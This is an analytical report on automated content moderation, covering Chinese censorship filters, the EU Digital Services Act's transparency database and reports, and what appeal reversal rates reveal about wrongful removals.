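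Both parts of this picture are now dated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have since adopted software that scans text, photographs and video in real time and can remove material automatically. The censors' tolerance of criticism also looks less certain. The deletion of cremation statistics in 2023 had no obvious connection to any gathering, and rules from 2019 and 2020 ban content that harms the image of revolutionary leaders, heroes and martyrs. The 2014 results are strong evidence about that period, but for later years they are only a useful hypothesis.

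### A commercial filter compared with human censors

Platforms can now buy a filter instead of building one. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examines an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. If many platforms bought the same product, they could all end up applying one supplier's idea of what is forbidden, whereas the 2014 sites each chose their own settings.

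Cao and colleagues used several real-world datasets to test how closely the system agreed with human censors, how much disguised keywords disrupted it, and how its responses varied between collective action and other political threats. They found "a notable gap" between the system's decisions and those of human censors. In their view, the product's main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which supports other methods of control in China, so they do not conclude from the gap that it is a failure.

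A gap of this kind is hard to interpret because the rate of agreement depends on the mix of posts in the test. Suppose, as an invented example, that human censors removed 100 posts out of 1,000, and that a filter flagged 60 of those and 40 of the 900 posts that the censors left up. The two would agree on 920 posts, or 92%. If the same filter, with the same error rates, were tested on 500 removed posts and 500 that stayed up, it would agree with the censors on about 78%, although it misses 40% of the removed posts in both tests. Researchers often use the second kind of dataset because a random sample of ordinary traffic would contain hardly any forbidden posts.

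When a filter and a human censor disagree, either may be wrong. Censors follow orders that change from week to week and sometimes depend on fine distinctions, such as the 2023 instruction to delete a band's songs but leave criticism of the band online. A commercial system trained last year would get that wrong. But censors who read thousands of items in a shift also make mistakes, and when one hastily deletes a harmless post, a filter that leaves it up has applied the rule better. To tell these cases apart, someone has to reread the posts where the two disagree and know what the orders were at the time.

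The test with disguised keywords bears on the weakness King had identified. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), a study of deletions on Weibo, reported no evidence yet of an arms race between users avoiding censorship and companies enforcing it. Once companies began checking for homophones, users presumably switched to other disguises. Software trained to recognise meaning should in principle be harder to evade than a word list, because the rest of the sentence still indicates the subject. But much depends on whether the system has encountered the disguise before, and a short post may contain few other clues.

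Collective action is worth testing separately from criticism. The human censors of 2013 and 2014 were mainly concerned with gatherings, but a company that sells filtering has to protect its customers from every kind of penalty. Platforms face legal penalties over insults to the nation's image as well as calls to protest, so the company has no obvious commercial reason to allow the criticism that human censors once let through.

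Cao and colleagues' conclusion about profiling implies that a filter's mistakes matter more, because they accumulate in a user's record instead of each just removing a single post. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts and a user writes 200 innocent posts in a year. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrongful flag would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would still be about 18%. Real errors are not independent. They would probably fall repeatedly on people whose dialect, slang or subject matter resembles forbidden speech, while most users would never be wrongly flagged.

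Even if the filter judged single posts poorly, an operator could use such a record to send suspicious users' posts to human reviewers first, or to help a company choose which users to report, as Chinese law requires. Testing a product can show which labels it attaches to people and texts, but not what customers and officials do with those labels.

### Search companies under the same law

All the search services that operate legally in China face the same regulators and much the same list of prohibited content, so their filters would be very similar if the law determined what they block. *Missing Links* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested this on eight platforms: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, the social media services Weibo, Douyin and Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao and the shopping site Jingdong. The researchers searched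 for people's names, content already known to be sensitive and, over a longer period, text from news articles. They then identified the exact words that caused each restriction.

Researchers found more than 60,000 rules censoring search results. Some blocked every result for a search. Others allowed results only from approved websites, which is harder for users to notice because the page still looks normal. Search companies can also hide a site for one search and show it for another, which the firewall usually cannot do with encrypted traffic.

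Baidu had more censorship rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches. Bing also hid results from more websites on average. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of censorship, since one rule covering every search that contains an official's name restricts more searches than a hundred rules that each require the name together with a particular scandal.

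Citizen Lab takes this as a bad sign for the idea that foreign companies would resist Chinese censorship better than local ones. One company is a small sample, but the result refutes the simple version of the idea. The tests don't show why Bing was stricter. A foreign firm may feel more exposed to punishment, or it may write cruder rules because it knows less about what officials care about. The filtering also affected users outside China. Batke and Edelson report that as of 2022, when users in the United States and Canada typed a search, Bing's autosuggestions left out names and phrases that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

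Differences between firms also limit any study of a single platform, since a researcher who tests Weibo learns mainly about Weibo.

### What outside tests miss

Even the posts that researchers planted in 2014 covered only the texts they thought to write. The forum software they examined could also hold posts based on the type of user, so a new account may be treated differently from a well-known dissident's. Profiling users makes this worse, because a test's result then depends on who appears to be writing. No test can recover what people decided not to write, and those missing posts also leave gaps in the data a filter learns from.

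Testing the firewall from outside has the same problem to a lesser degree. Wu and colleagues found that it blocked 479 of the 10,000 most popular sites for connections starting in China, but only 411 for connections coming in. A test run only from outside would have missed google.com and nyt.com, among others. The Henan firewall ignores incoming traffic, so nobody could have found it from abroad.

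Filtering of private messages is still harder to test. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues summarise more than a decade of work on it in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In 2011 researchers could examine the keyword filter in TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, because most of the filtering took place on the user's own device. WeChat filters on its servers, so researchers have had to send messages and images and infer the rules from what fails to arrive. A 2016 study used this method to show that some combinations of keywords triggered censorship. Such tests can establish that a rule exists, but not how many messages between ordinary people it stops or how many of those were harmless, because only the company has the traffic data.

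Intent is the hardest thing to test. A .com.au address may be blocked because of a policy or a typing error, and the traffic looks identical. King and colleagues infer from the tolerance of criticism that Chinese leaders use it to find out which local officials are failing. This is plausible, but randomly assigning posts can't prove it. They are more careful about the origin of the collective-action pattern, writing that no evidence exists on whether a person or committee in the government set such a rule or whether it emerged from the combined decisions of many thousands of censors. A classifier trained on those deletions would learn the pattern in either case.

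## What platforms report about their automated moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to report their own moderation decisions. It has produced the largest body of official records on automated moderation. Researchers who test a filter from outside learn only about the posts they planted or copied before removal. The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

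### A notice for each decision and a report every six months

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or hides a post, stops payments to its author or suspends an account must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The platform must name the law or the clause of its own terms that the user broke, and say whether software was involved. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023.

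Each database entry has 35 fields. The platform must choose one of seventeen categories for the violation but can leave optional fields empty. Three of the categories are catch-alls. Under Article 17(4), reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), nobody has set a benchmark for this precision, so platforms decide how much detail is enough, and most entries cite only a breach of the platform's terms.

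Platforms do not have to issue a statement when they remove content on the order of a court or public authority. Such orders appear only as totals, by country and type of content, in the transparency reports platforms must also publish. The database therefore records what companies do under their own rules, and researchers cannot use it to trace individual government demands.

Article 15(1)(e) requires these reports to describe any automated moderation and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms, which report every six months, to break these indicators down by each of the 24 official EU languages.

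At first each company chose its own measure. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported a "specific accuracy" of 98.6%. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template, which platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. They must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system and explain their choice of indicators. The largest platforms published their first reports in this format in February 2026.

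### Uniform decisions across Europe

*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the most detailed study of where these decisions apply, analysed 439 million statements from the database's first four months. The statements came from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, though TikTok alone supplied 235 million. Platforms made the vast majority of the decisions automatically, and applied 99.13% of them across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

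EU countries have different speech laws, so decisions this uniform must mostly enforce company rules. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported a meaningful number of single-country decisions. These more often began with a notification from a user or other outside party, and they took longer. TikTok's median delay for decisions limited to France was more than 30 days, and some of YouTube's medians exceeded 100.

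Papaevangelou and Votta found that automation was associated with faster moderation, but platforms probably leave spam and copies of known material to software and send the difficult posts to people, who would be slower whatever tools they had. The database does not contain the posts, so it cannot show whether software would decide the same case faster and equally well. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content, which the law does not require in a statement, so nobody could check whether software treated some languages worse than others.

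### Two accounts of the same decisions

Since the template now uses the same categories as the database, researchers can compare the two at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. The table gives the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, which should be about the same in both sources.

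| Platform | Transparency Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
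| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

The gaps change direction between periods, so researchers cannot correct for them as they could for a steady undercount. For earlier periods, Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram's report gave 5.4 million more account terminations than the database in the third reporting period and 5.3 million fewer in the fourth. They also cite an independent audit by Ernst & Young, which found that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two.

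The two sources also disagree about automation. X filed only about 220,000 statements, nearly all about synthetic media such as deepfakes, and marked nearly all its decisions as not automated. Yet it recorded making nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible, since human reviewers would be unlikely to find and judge so many deepfakes within hours. X may have filled in the date field with a default value. If so, its records of when it acted would be wrong, and the label "not automated" might be right.

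Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no database entries as fully automated, so a measurement based on the database alone would give a rate of zero. Pinterest's report gave very high levels of full automation, but in the database it described 99% of its decisions as partially automated, following detection by non-automated means. The companies may define "partially automated" differently, but Trujillo and colleagues note that the data are not enough to determine the cause of these discrepancies.

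Some platforms also filed late. X submitted nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and its median delay between making a decision and entering it in the database was almost 31 days. TikTok missed 36 days and had a median delay of about 18 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day with almost no delay, so prompt filing is feasible, at least for platforms with fewer decisions to report.

### The published accuracy figures

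Trujillo and colleagues also collected the overall accuracy, precision and recall that each platform reported for its automated moderation. The last column of the table adds a consistency check. If a platform calculated all three figures from the same set of items, they determine what share of that set broke the rules. With A for accuracy, p for precision, r for recall and b for that share, the misses make up b(1 − r) of the set and the wrongful removals make up rb(1 − p)/p. Together these are all the errors, or 1 − A, so

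b = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | about 1% at most |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible (over 100%) |
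| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The implied shares of forbidden content are approximate because several platforms seem to have rounded to two decimal places, but rounding cannot explain a range from 1% to 96%. Forbidden content is rare on an ordinary feed, so TikTok, X and Pinterest cannot have measured their software on ordinary traffic. TikTok's figures would also mean that its software wrongly flagged more than 40% of the permitted items it was tested on. That rate would be implausible for a whole platform, but it could happen in a set of posts already suspected of breaking the rules. Recall measured on such a set leaves out every violation that nobody suspected.

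Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. The company may have averaged figures from several systems or countries, which is an ordinary way to summarize, but the result does not describe any actual filter.

YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content although its software caught only about one violation in 670, which is possible because violations are so rare. This low recall, or share of violations caught, would be less alarming if YouTube compared only what software removed without human involvement with all the violations found by any means, as it may have done. Trujillo and colleagues cite the near-perfect recall for advertisements as a reason to doubt that the figures are comparable.

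By Facebook's own measure, its automated systems had a recall of 52%, meaning they missed almost half of the rule-breaking content. Their precision was 96%, but even a 4% error rate across the 172 million own-initiative actions Facebook reported in those six months would mean about 6.9 million mistakes. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the precision figure covers automated removals, while many of the actions were against accounts.

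The platforms may also define a correct decision differently. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that neither the DSA nor the template specifies what "accuracy" should be computed from. A platform can have people recheck a random sample of removals, or it can count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct. The second method takes almost no work, but a platform that used it could raise its score by granting fewer appeals. Rechecking a sample is better, but the reviewers typically share the rulebook, training and tools of the system they are checking, so they may repeat its mistakes.

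Agarwal and colleagues work at Meta, which has an interest in how regulators read these numbers, and their paper is theoretical, with no measurements. But their criticism applies to Meta as much as to any other company. They add that the law does not require platforms to declare a target in advance, so a published precision of 86% does not count as missing one. The template does require companies to describe their method, so readers can at least find out which kind of number a company has published.

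The figures by language are the least complete, although they would matter a great deal to speakers of smaller languages.

| Platform | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | all 24 official languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | figures by country instead |
| Pinterest | no breakdown |

Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, whose figures they elsewhere describe as broken down by country. Country is a poor substitute for language, since Belgium has three official languages and a figure for Germany would mix German posts with Turkish and Arabic ones. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content and used countries as a proxy. Even full compliance would leave out Arabic, the language in which Meta's filters reportedly performed badly, because it is not an official EU language.

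### Looking for an election in the records

In the risk assessments that the DSA also requires, platforms told the Commission that they had taken special measures for the European Parliament election of 6–9 June 2024. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for signs of this in 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms, covering March to October 2024. They compared the number of decisions and the delay between posting and decision across three periods: before the vote, between the vote and the election of the Commission's president on 18 July, and afterwards. They also examined the largest spikes individually.

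Moderation stayed broadly stable throughout, and almost none of the spikes had a visible connection to the election. The exception was on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments for election misinformation about 45 days after users had posted them. LinkedIn reported these actions under the specific category for harm to elections. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, but its explanations were too generic for the researchers to tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

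A stable count is weak evidence that platforms did nothing special. A company could have hired more election staff, or added warnings and links to official information, without removing more posts. It could also have removed more election posts while some other kind of removal fell, and generic labels would have hidden both changes. Across the eight platforms, an average of 41% of the latest statements used the vague category "scope of platform service", down only slightly from 43% in the database's first 100 days. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

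The records also contain plain errors. On 10 May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which the decision was dated before the content was published. These were only about 0.1% of its entries that day, but a simple date check would have caught them.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X, partly over their handling of risks to elections. Tessa and colleagues expected to find traces of such failings in the database but found none. They conclude that the database provides "formal transparency", in which platforms publish what the law requires, but not "actionable transparency" that regulators and researchers can use.

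### Do the records make platforms accountable?

In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission argues that the reports are useful because anyone can now compare how many decisions platforms take on matters such as scams or the protection of minors, and can check the reports against the database. It expects this to help civil society and regulators protect users' rights, including freedom of speech.

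Part of this case holds up well, because nobody outside X would know about the contradiction without both sets of records. Papaevangelou and Votta similarly regard the database as a turning point, despite its faults, because it lets researchers and campaigners examine platforms' behaviour without first asking the companies for permission.

X has not corrected the contradiction between its database entries and its own reports about automation, which researchers had noticed by early 2024. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, but X still marked 99% of its decisions as manual in the autumn of 2024 and nearly all of them in the second half of 2025.

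At best, the records show that a platform made a decision, on what date and under which heading, and even the date may be unreliable. They do not include the post, a link to it or any identifier that would let an outsider find it. If one platform removed a million abusive posts, another removed 600,000 abusive posts and 400,000 news reports about abuse, and both cited their hate speech rules for each removal, their entries could be identical. Affected users know what they posted and can challenge the decision, but they see only their own cases.

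Publishing the removed posts would expose the personal information that many of them contain and put illegal material back into circulation. The DSA instead gives some outsiders access under controlled conditions. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists yearly independent audits, a channel for anonymous whistleblowers, and access to internal data for researchers vetted by national regulators.

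The last of these, under Article 40, could close the largest gap. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) notes that comparing a company's reports with its entries in the database tests only whether the company is consistent, because it wrote both. The paper proposes that regulators or vetted researchers obtain the moderated posts, classify them independently, work out what each statement should have contained and compare that with what the platform filed. At this scale they would need AI to classify the posts, so the check would also have an error rate.

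## What reversed decisions prove about wrongful removals

Outsiders cannot recheck a platform's removals because the public records leave out the posts. But the people who wrote the posts can appeal, and a platform that restores a post on appeal usually admits a mistake. The DSA requires platforms to hear appeals free of charge and report the outcomes. Platforms have now made tens of millions of these admissions, which are the largest body of evidence about wrongful removals in Europe, but people often misread them.

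### Fifty million reversals and the missing total

Users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (17 February 2026). Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that the Commission now cites this figure in answer to American critics who call the DSA a censorship tool.

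The press release doesn't give the total number of decisions platforms made in those two years. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.71 billion statements of reasons in August 2026, but it counts only the previous 180 days. heise online's *50 million times right* compares the reversals with "over 3.6 billion" statements, which it treats as the whole archive. At the August 2026 rate, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, and the 50 million reversals would be about 0.3% of them. This estimate is rough because the number of platforms that file statements keeps changing. An exact total should be available, since the database's dashboard keeps aggregate figures for five years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

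Even an exact total would be a poor measure of restrictions on speech, because it would include product delistings. Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of these a month, according to Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a compilation of the official data on a personal website. The eight big social media platforms together filed only 630 million statements in the whole second half of 2025.

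Shopping services also inflate the count of reversals. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the reports that the largest services filed for the second half of 2025. These services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39%) of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. Rates vary greatly between services.

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
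| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon made about 2.8 million of these reversals, roughly one in six, and many of them probably concerned products. Google Search received more complaints than any other service but disclosed no outcomes. If the Commission's 165 million appeals include complaints with undisclosed outcomes, the reversal rate among appeals with a known outcome is higher than 30%.

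The Commission's figure also combines decisions by software with decisions by people, and deleted posts with suspended accounts. Platforms marked 42% of the statements on the database's front page in August 2026 as fully automated, but the Commission does not break down the reversals by automation, so it is unclear whether software made most of the 50 million mistakes. The platforms' own labels would not settle this, because Facebook and Instagram report extensive full automation in one set of records and none in the other. Some platforms offered appeals before the DSA required them, so the law did not cause all 50 million reversals.

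### What outside reviewers see

A user can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the review body Meta created and funded (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Its staff decide whether a platform followed its own rules, interpreting those rules with reference to human rights. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they do not have to carry out the decisions.

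Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. By the end of March it had decided almost 10,300.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Cases where staff saw the content | Platform overturned in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
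| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the centre never received the content from the platform and ruled for the user by default. These decisions show that a platform did not cooperate, but they don't show whether it misjudged the post.

Default decisions also distort other published figures. Maynard reports that out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025 and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be the ones that reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Default decisions are a third explanation, and probably the main one. Users won 88% of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided if defaults count as wins, compared with 59% of the cases in which its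 staff saw the content.

The evidence is thinnest on removals and suspensions. The centre's staff can follow the user's link to read a post that is still up, but they depend on the platform to send a copy of a removed one. In about two-thirds of the removal cases, the platform did not send one.

There is almost no evidence for suspended accounts. More than 14,000 people have asked the centre to review a suspension since June 2025. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram. The centre says that platforms sometimes cannot find the post, or send the text of the user's profile instead. YouTube told Courthouse News that it could not share user data because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, though the two have since agreed on terms. The 35% overturn rate describes only the roughly 3% of eligible suspension cases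 for which platforms sent content. Platforms may have found it easiest to send content when the violation was plain.

The centre has much more material on hate speech, though here the alleged mistakes are posts wrongly left up, not wrongful removals. Its staff reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. Davies's *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* concludes that platforms are "systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies".

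The 70% figure alone cannot support that conclusion. Of the disputes about content left up in which the centre saw the post, more than 1,000 came from three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech. Their staff know the platforms' rules and choose posts they expect to violate those rules. One of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases, most of which concerned posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or nobody had assessed. This is good evidence that the filters miss hate speech in Slovak, but it does not show what share they miss or how often a platform is right when it leaves a reported post up.

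Platforms rarely act on these findings. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, the centre knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The reversal rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform errs, though Maynard calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

In this invented example, a filter removes a million posts, 50,000 of which (5%) broke no rule, and appeal reviewers never make a mistake. Only the share of users who appeal varies in the table.

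| Wrongly removed users who appeal | Rightly removed users who appeal | Reversed appeals | Reversals as a share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10,000 of 19,500 (51%) | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 10,000 of 57,500 (17%) | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 500 of 48,000 (1%) | 0.05% |

The filter makes exactly the same mistakes in each row, yet the reversal rate runs from 1% to 51%. If e is the share of removals that are wrongful, w the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, and g the share of rightly removed users who appeal, then

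reversal rate = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·g).

Platforms publish the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed removals they overturn. Outsiders can't calculate the error rate from it because they don't know how often people appeal wrongful removals or how often they appeal correct ones. The reversal rate equals the error rate only when people appeal both kinds equally often, which is unlikely, because people who believe they broke no rule have more reason to object.

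TikTok's 46% and YouTube's 10% therefore do not show that TikTok's filters are worse. YouTube's users may contest more of the correct removals, perhaps because some users earn money from their videos. The two companies may also judge appeals by different standards.

Agarwal and colleagues reject one method of correcting for this in moderation, which is to compare the errors that the platform's auditors find in a random sample with those that users expose by appealing. If the two lists were independent, their overlap would indicate how many errors both had missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting the tagged ones in a later catch. But auditors are more likely to notice obvious mistakes, and users are more likely to appeal them, so the lists are not independent and the estimate becomes too unstable to use.

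### A minimum that holds whoever appeals

Their own paper uses appeals for a more modest purpose. In each row of the table above, the last column stays below the true error rate of 5%. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison prove that this is always true under certain conditions. The result is purely theoretical and does not depend on their employment at Meta, although a company that loses many appeals has reason to welcome an argument that its reversal rate is not its error rate.

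Take a defined group of automated removals, such as those made under one policy, in one language, during one quarter. Let D be the number of removals in the group and F the number that were wrongful, which nobody can observe directly. Let R be the number that the platform reversed on appeal. The platform has judged each reversed removal to be wrong under its own rule and on the original evidence. The reversed removals are therefore a subset of the wrongful ones, and

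R ≤ F.

Some reversals are not real admissions of error. The user may have supplied new evidence, the rule may have changed, or the platform may have restored the post out of goodwill. If ε is the share of reversals of this kind, then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

Dividing both sides by D gives a minimum for the share of removals that were wrongful. Now suppose that the platform declared beforehand that at most a share b of its removals would be wrong, which the paper calls its error budget. The platform missed its target if

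(1 − ε)R / D > b.

In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3%. The reversals amount to 4.7% of removals, which is over the budget. The platform could reply that some of the reversals were not genuine. To get back within the budget, it would have to show that no more than 30,000 of the 47,000 were, so that

ε = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%.

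In other words, the platform would have to have been wrong in more than a third of the appeals it granted. Publishing this break-even value lets readers judge whether that is believable without anyone measuring ε first.

The minimum holds even if people who appeal are not typical, which is the usual objection to appeals data. If few people appeal, R falls and the minimum becomes less informative, but it remains true. It also holds while appeals are still arriving, because a partial count can't be higher than the final one. In the example, the platform would pass its budget after about 64% of the eventual reversals. If it were heading for 150,000 reversals, it would pass the budget after 20%, possibly months before the DSA's six-month appeal window closed.

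The proof requires every reversal to be of a removal counted in D. Reversals made between July and September may concern posts removed in June, and a company's log of restored posts may include bulk restorations unrelated to appeals. When the test finds a missed target, Agarwal and colleagues consider such a mismatch the most likely explanation, and they advise companies to rule it out first.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for misses. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts but leaves up another 140,000 until users report them. Even if every one of its removals was correct, its recall cannot exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This calculation is easier to get wrong because D must include every way the platform removes forbidden content. If D leaves out a second filter's correct removals, the calculated maximum will be too low.

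### A rough trial on TikTok and YouTube

Published figures allow a crude version of the test for removals. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reported 258.69 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. It also reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. By Maynard's figures, it reversed its decision on about 7.1 million complaints in the same six months. That is 2.8% of the actions, slightly more than the 2.4% implied by its precision, which should also include mistakes that nobody appealed.

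The contradiction would disappear if more than about 13% of the reversals were not admissions of error in those actions. This is quite possible, because people who report a post can also complain when the platform leaves it up, so some of the reversals may be removals. Others may concern decisions made before July, or decisions that a person made, which the precision figure does not cover. If the total is instead the 169 million actions that TikTok entered in the public database, the reversals would come to 4.2% of actions and the 13% threshold would rise to about 43%. The result depends heavily on which of TikTok's two totals is right, and nobody outside the company can tell.

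YouTube's figures illustrate how little a low number of reversals proves. YouTube reversed about 670,000 decisions after complaints. Even if all of them concerned user content, they would amount to 2.2% of its roughly 30 million actions against such content. But YouTube's own figure of 86% precision for user content implies that about 14% of its automated removals were wrong. If the 2.2% and the 14% describe the same actions, appeals exposed at most about one in six of these mistakes.

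### What the minimum leaves out

A filter can stay under its reversal budget and still work badly, because the count leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed. For some groups of removals, the test could never find a problem. If users can appeal only 2% of the removals in a group, reversals cannot exceed a 3% budget however bad the filter is. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such groups as "uninformative" rather than clean.

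People who do not know they can appeal, or who struggle with the form, get less protection from a test that relies on appeals. The paper warns that the method cannot show whether a filter treats groups of people equally. A filter that wrongly removes many posts in a minority language could easily pass the test if few speakers of that language appeal.

The platform also decides which appeals succeed. Its appeal reviewers, like its auditors, may misread a rule in the same way as the filter. If both the filter and the reviewer treat a harmless slang word as a slur, the removal will stand and R will not rise. Even when reviewers read the rules correctly, a removal counts as wrong only if it broke the platform's own rules.

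Decisions by outside dispute bodies suggest that platforms reject appeals they should grant. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. But few users take a dispute this far, and those who do are not a random sample. Agarwal and colleagues point out that wrongly rejected appeals make R too low, so the minimum is weaker but still valid. Problems with internal appeals appear to be common. KPMG, an accounting firm that compared the independent audits required by the DSA, found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, especially on the handling of complaints.

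A company can also lower R deliberately by granting fewer appeals or restricting who may appeal. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Many of these may have been justified, since a platform that receives millions of complaints probably gets many unfounded ones, but the company that made the contested decisions also judges which complaints are unfounded.

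Agarwal and colleagues explain why testing reversals against the platform's audit, instead of a declared target, would not measure the filter's quality. An audit of a random sample produces a range for the number of wrongful removals, and an alarm could sound when reversals exceed the top of that range. Reversals cannot exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they can pass the top of the range only if the true number is also above it or one of the test's assumptions is false. If the assumptions hold and the range's upper limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, the alarm would sound at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the filter became. If the filter got worse and the audit recorded this correctly, the range would move up too and the alarm would not sound. The alarm can usefully reveal that the audit or the records are faulty. The rough trial on TikTok could reveal no more than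 that, because TikTok's 97.6% is a result, not a declared target.

Testing whether a company missed its target therefore requires a declared target, and EU law does not require platforms to declare one in advance. Agarwal and colleagues propose that companies publish an error budget for each defined group of removals before the period begins, and set it independently of the appeal count. Companies would have an incentive to choose a budget so generous that they could never miss it. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore require them to publish the same target they use internally, and to publish any change with a reason. That might work, but a regulator would need access to internal documents to enforce it. A regulator might instead set the budget itself, but it would then have to decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable in, say, terrorism cases compared with nudity.

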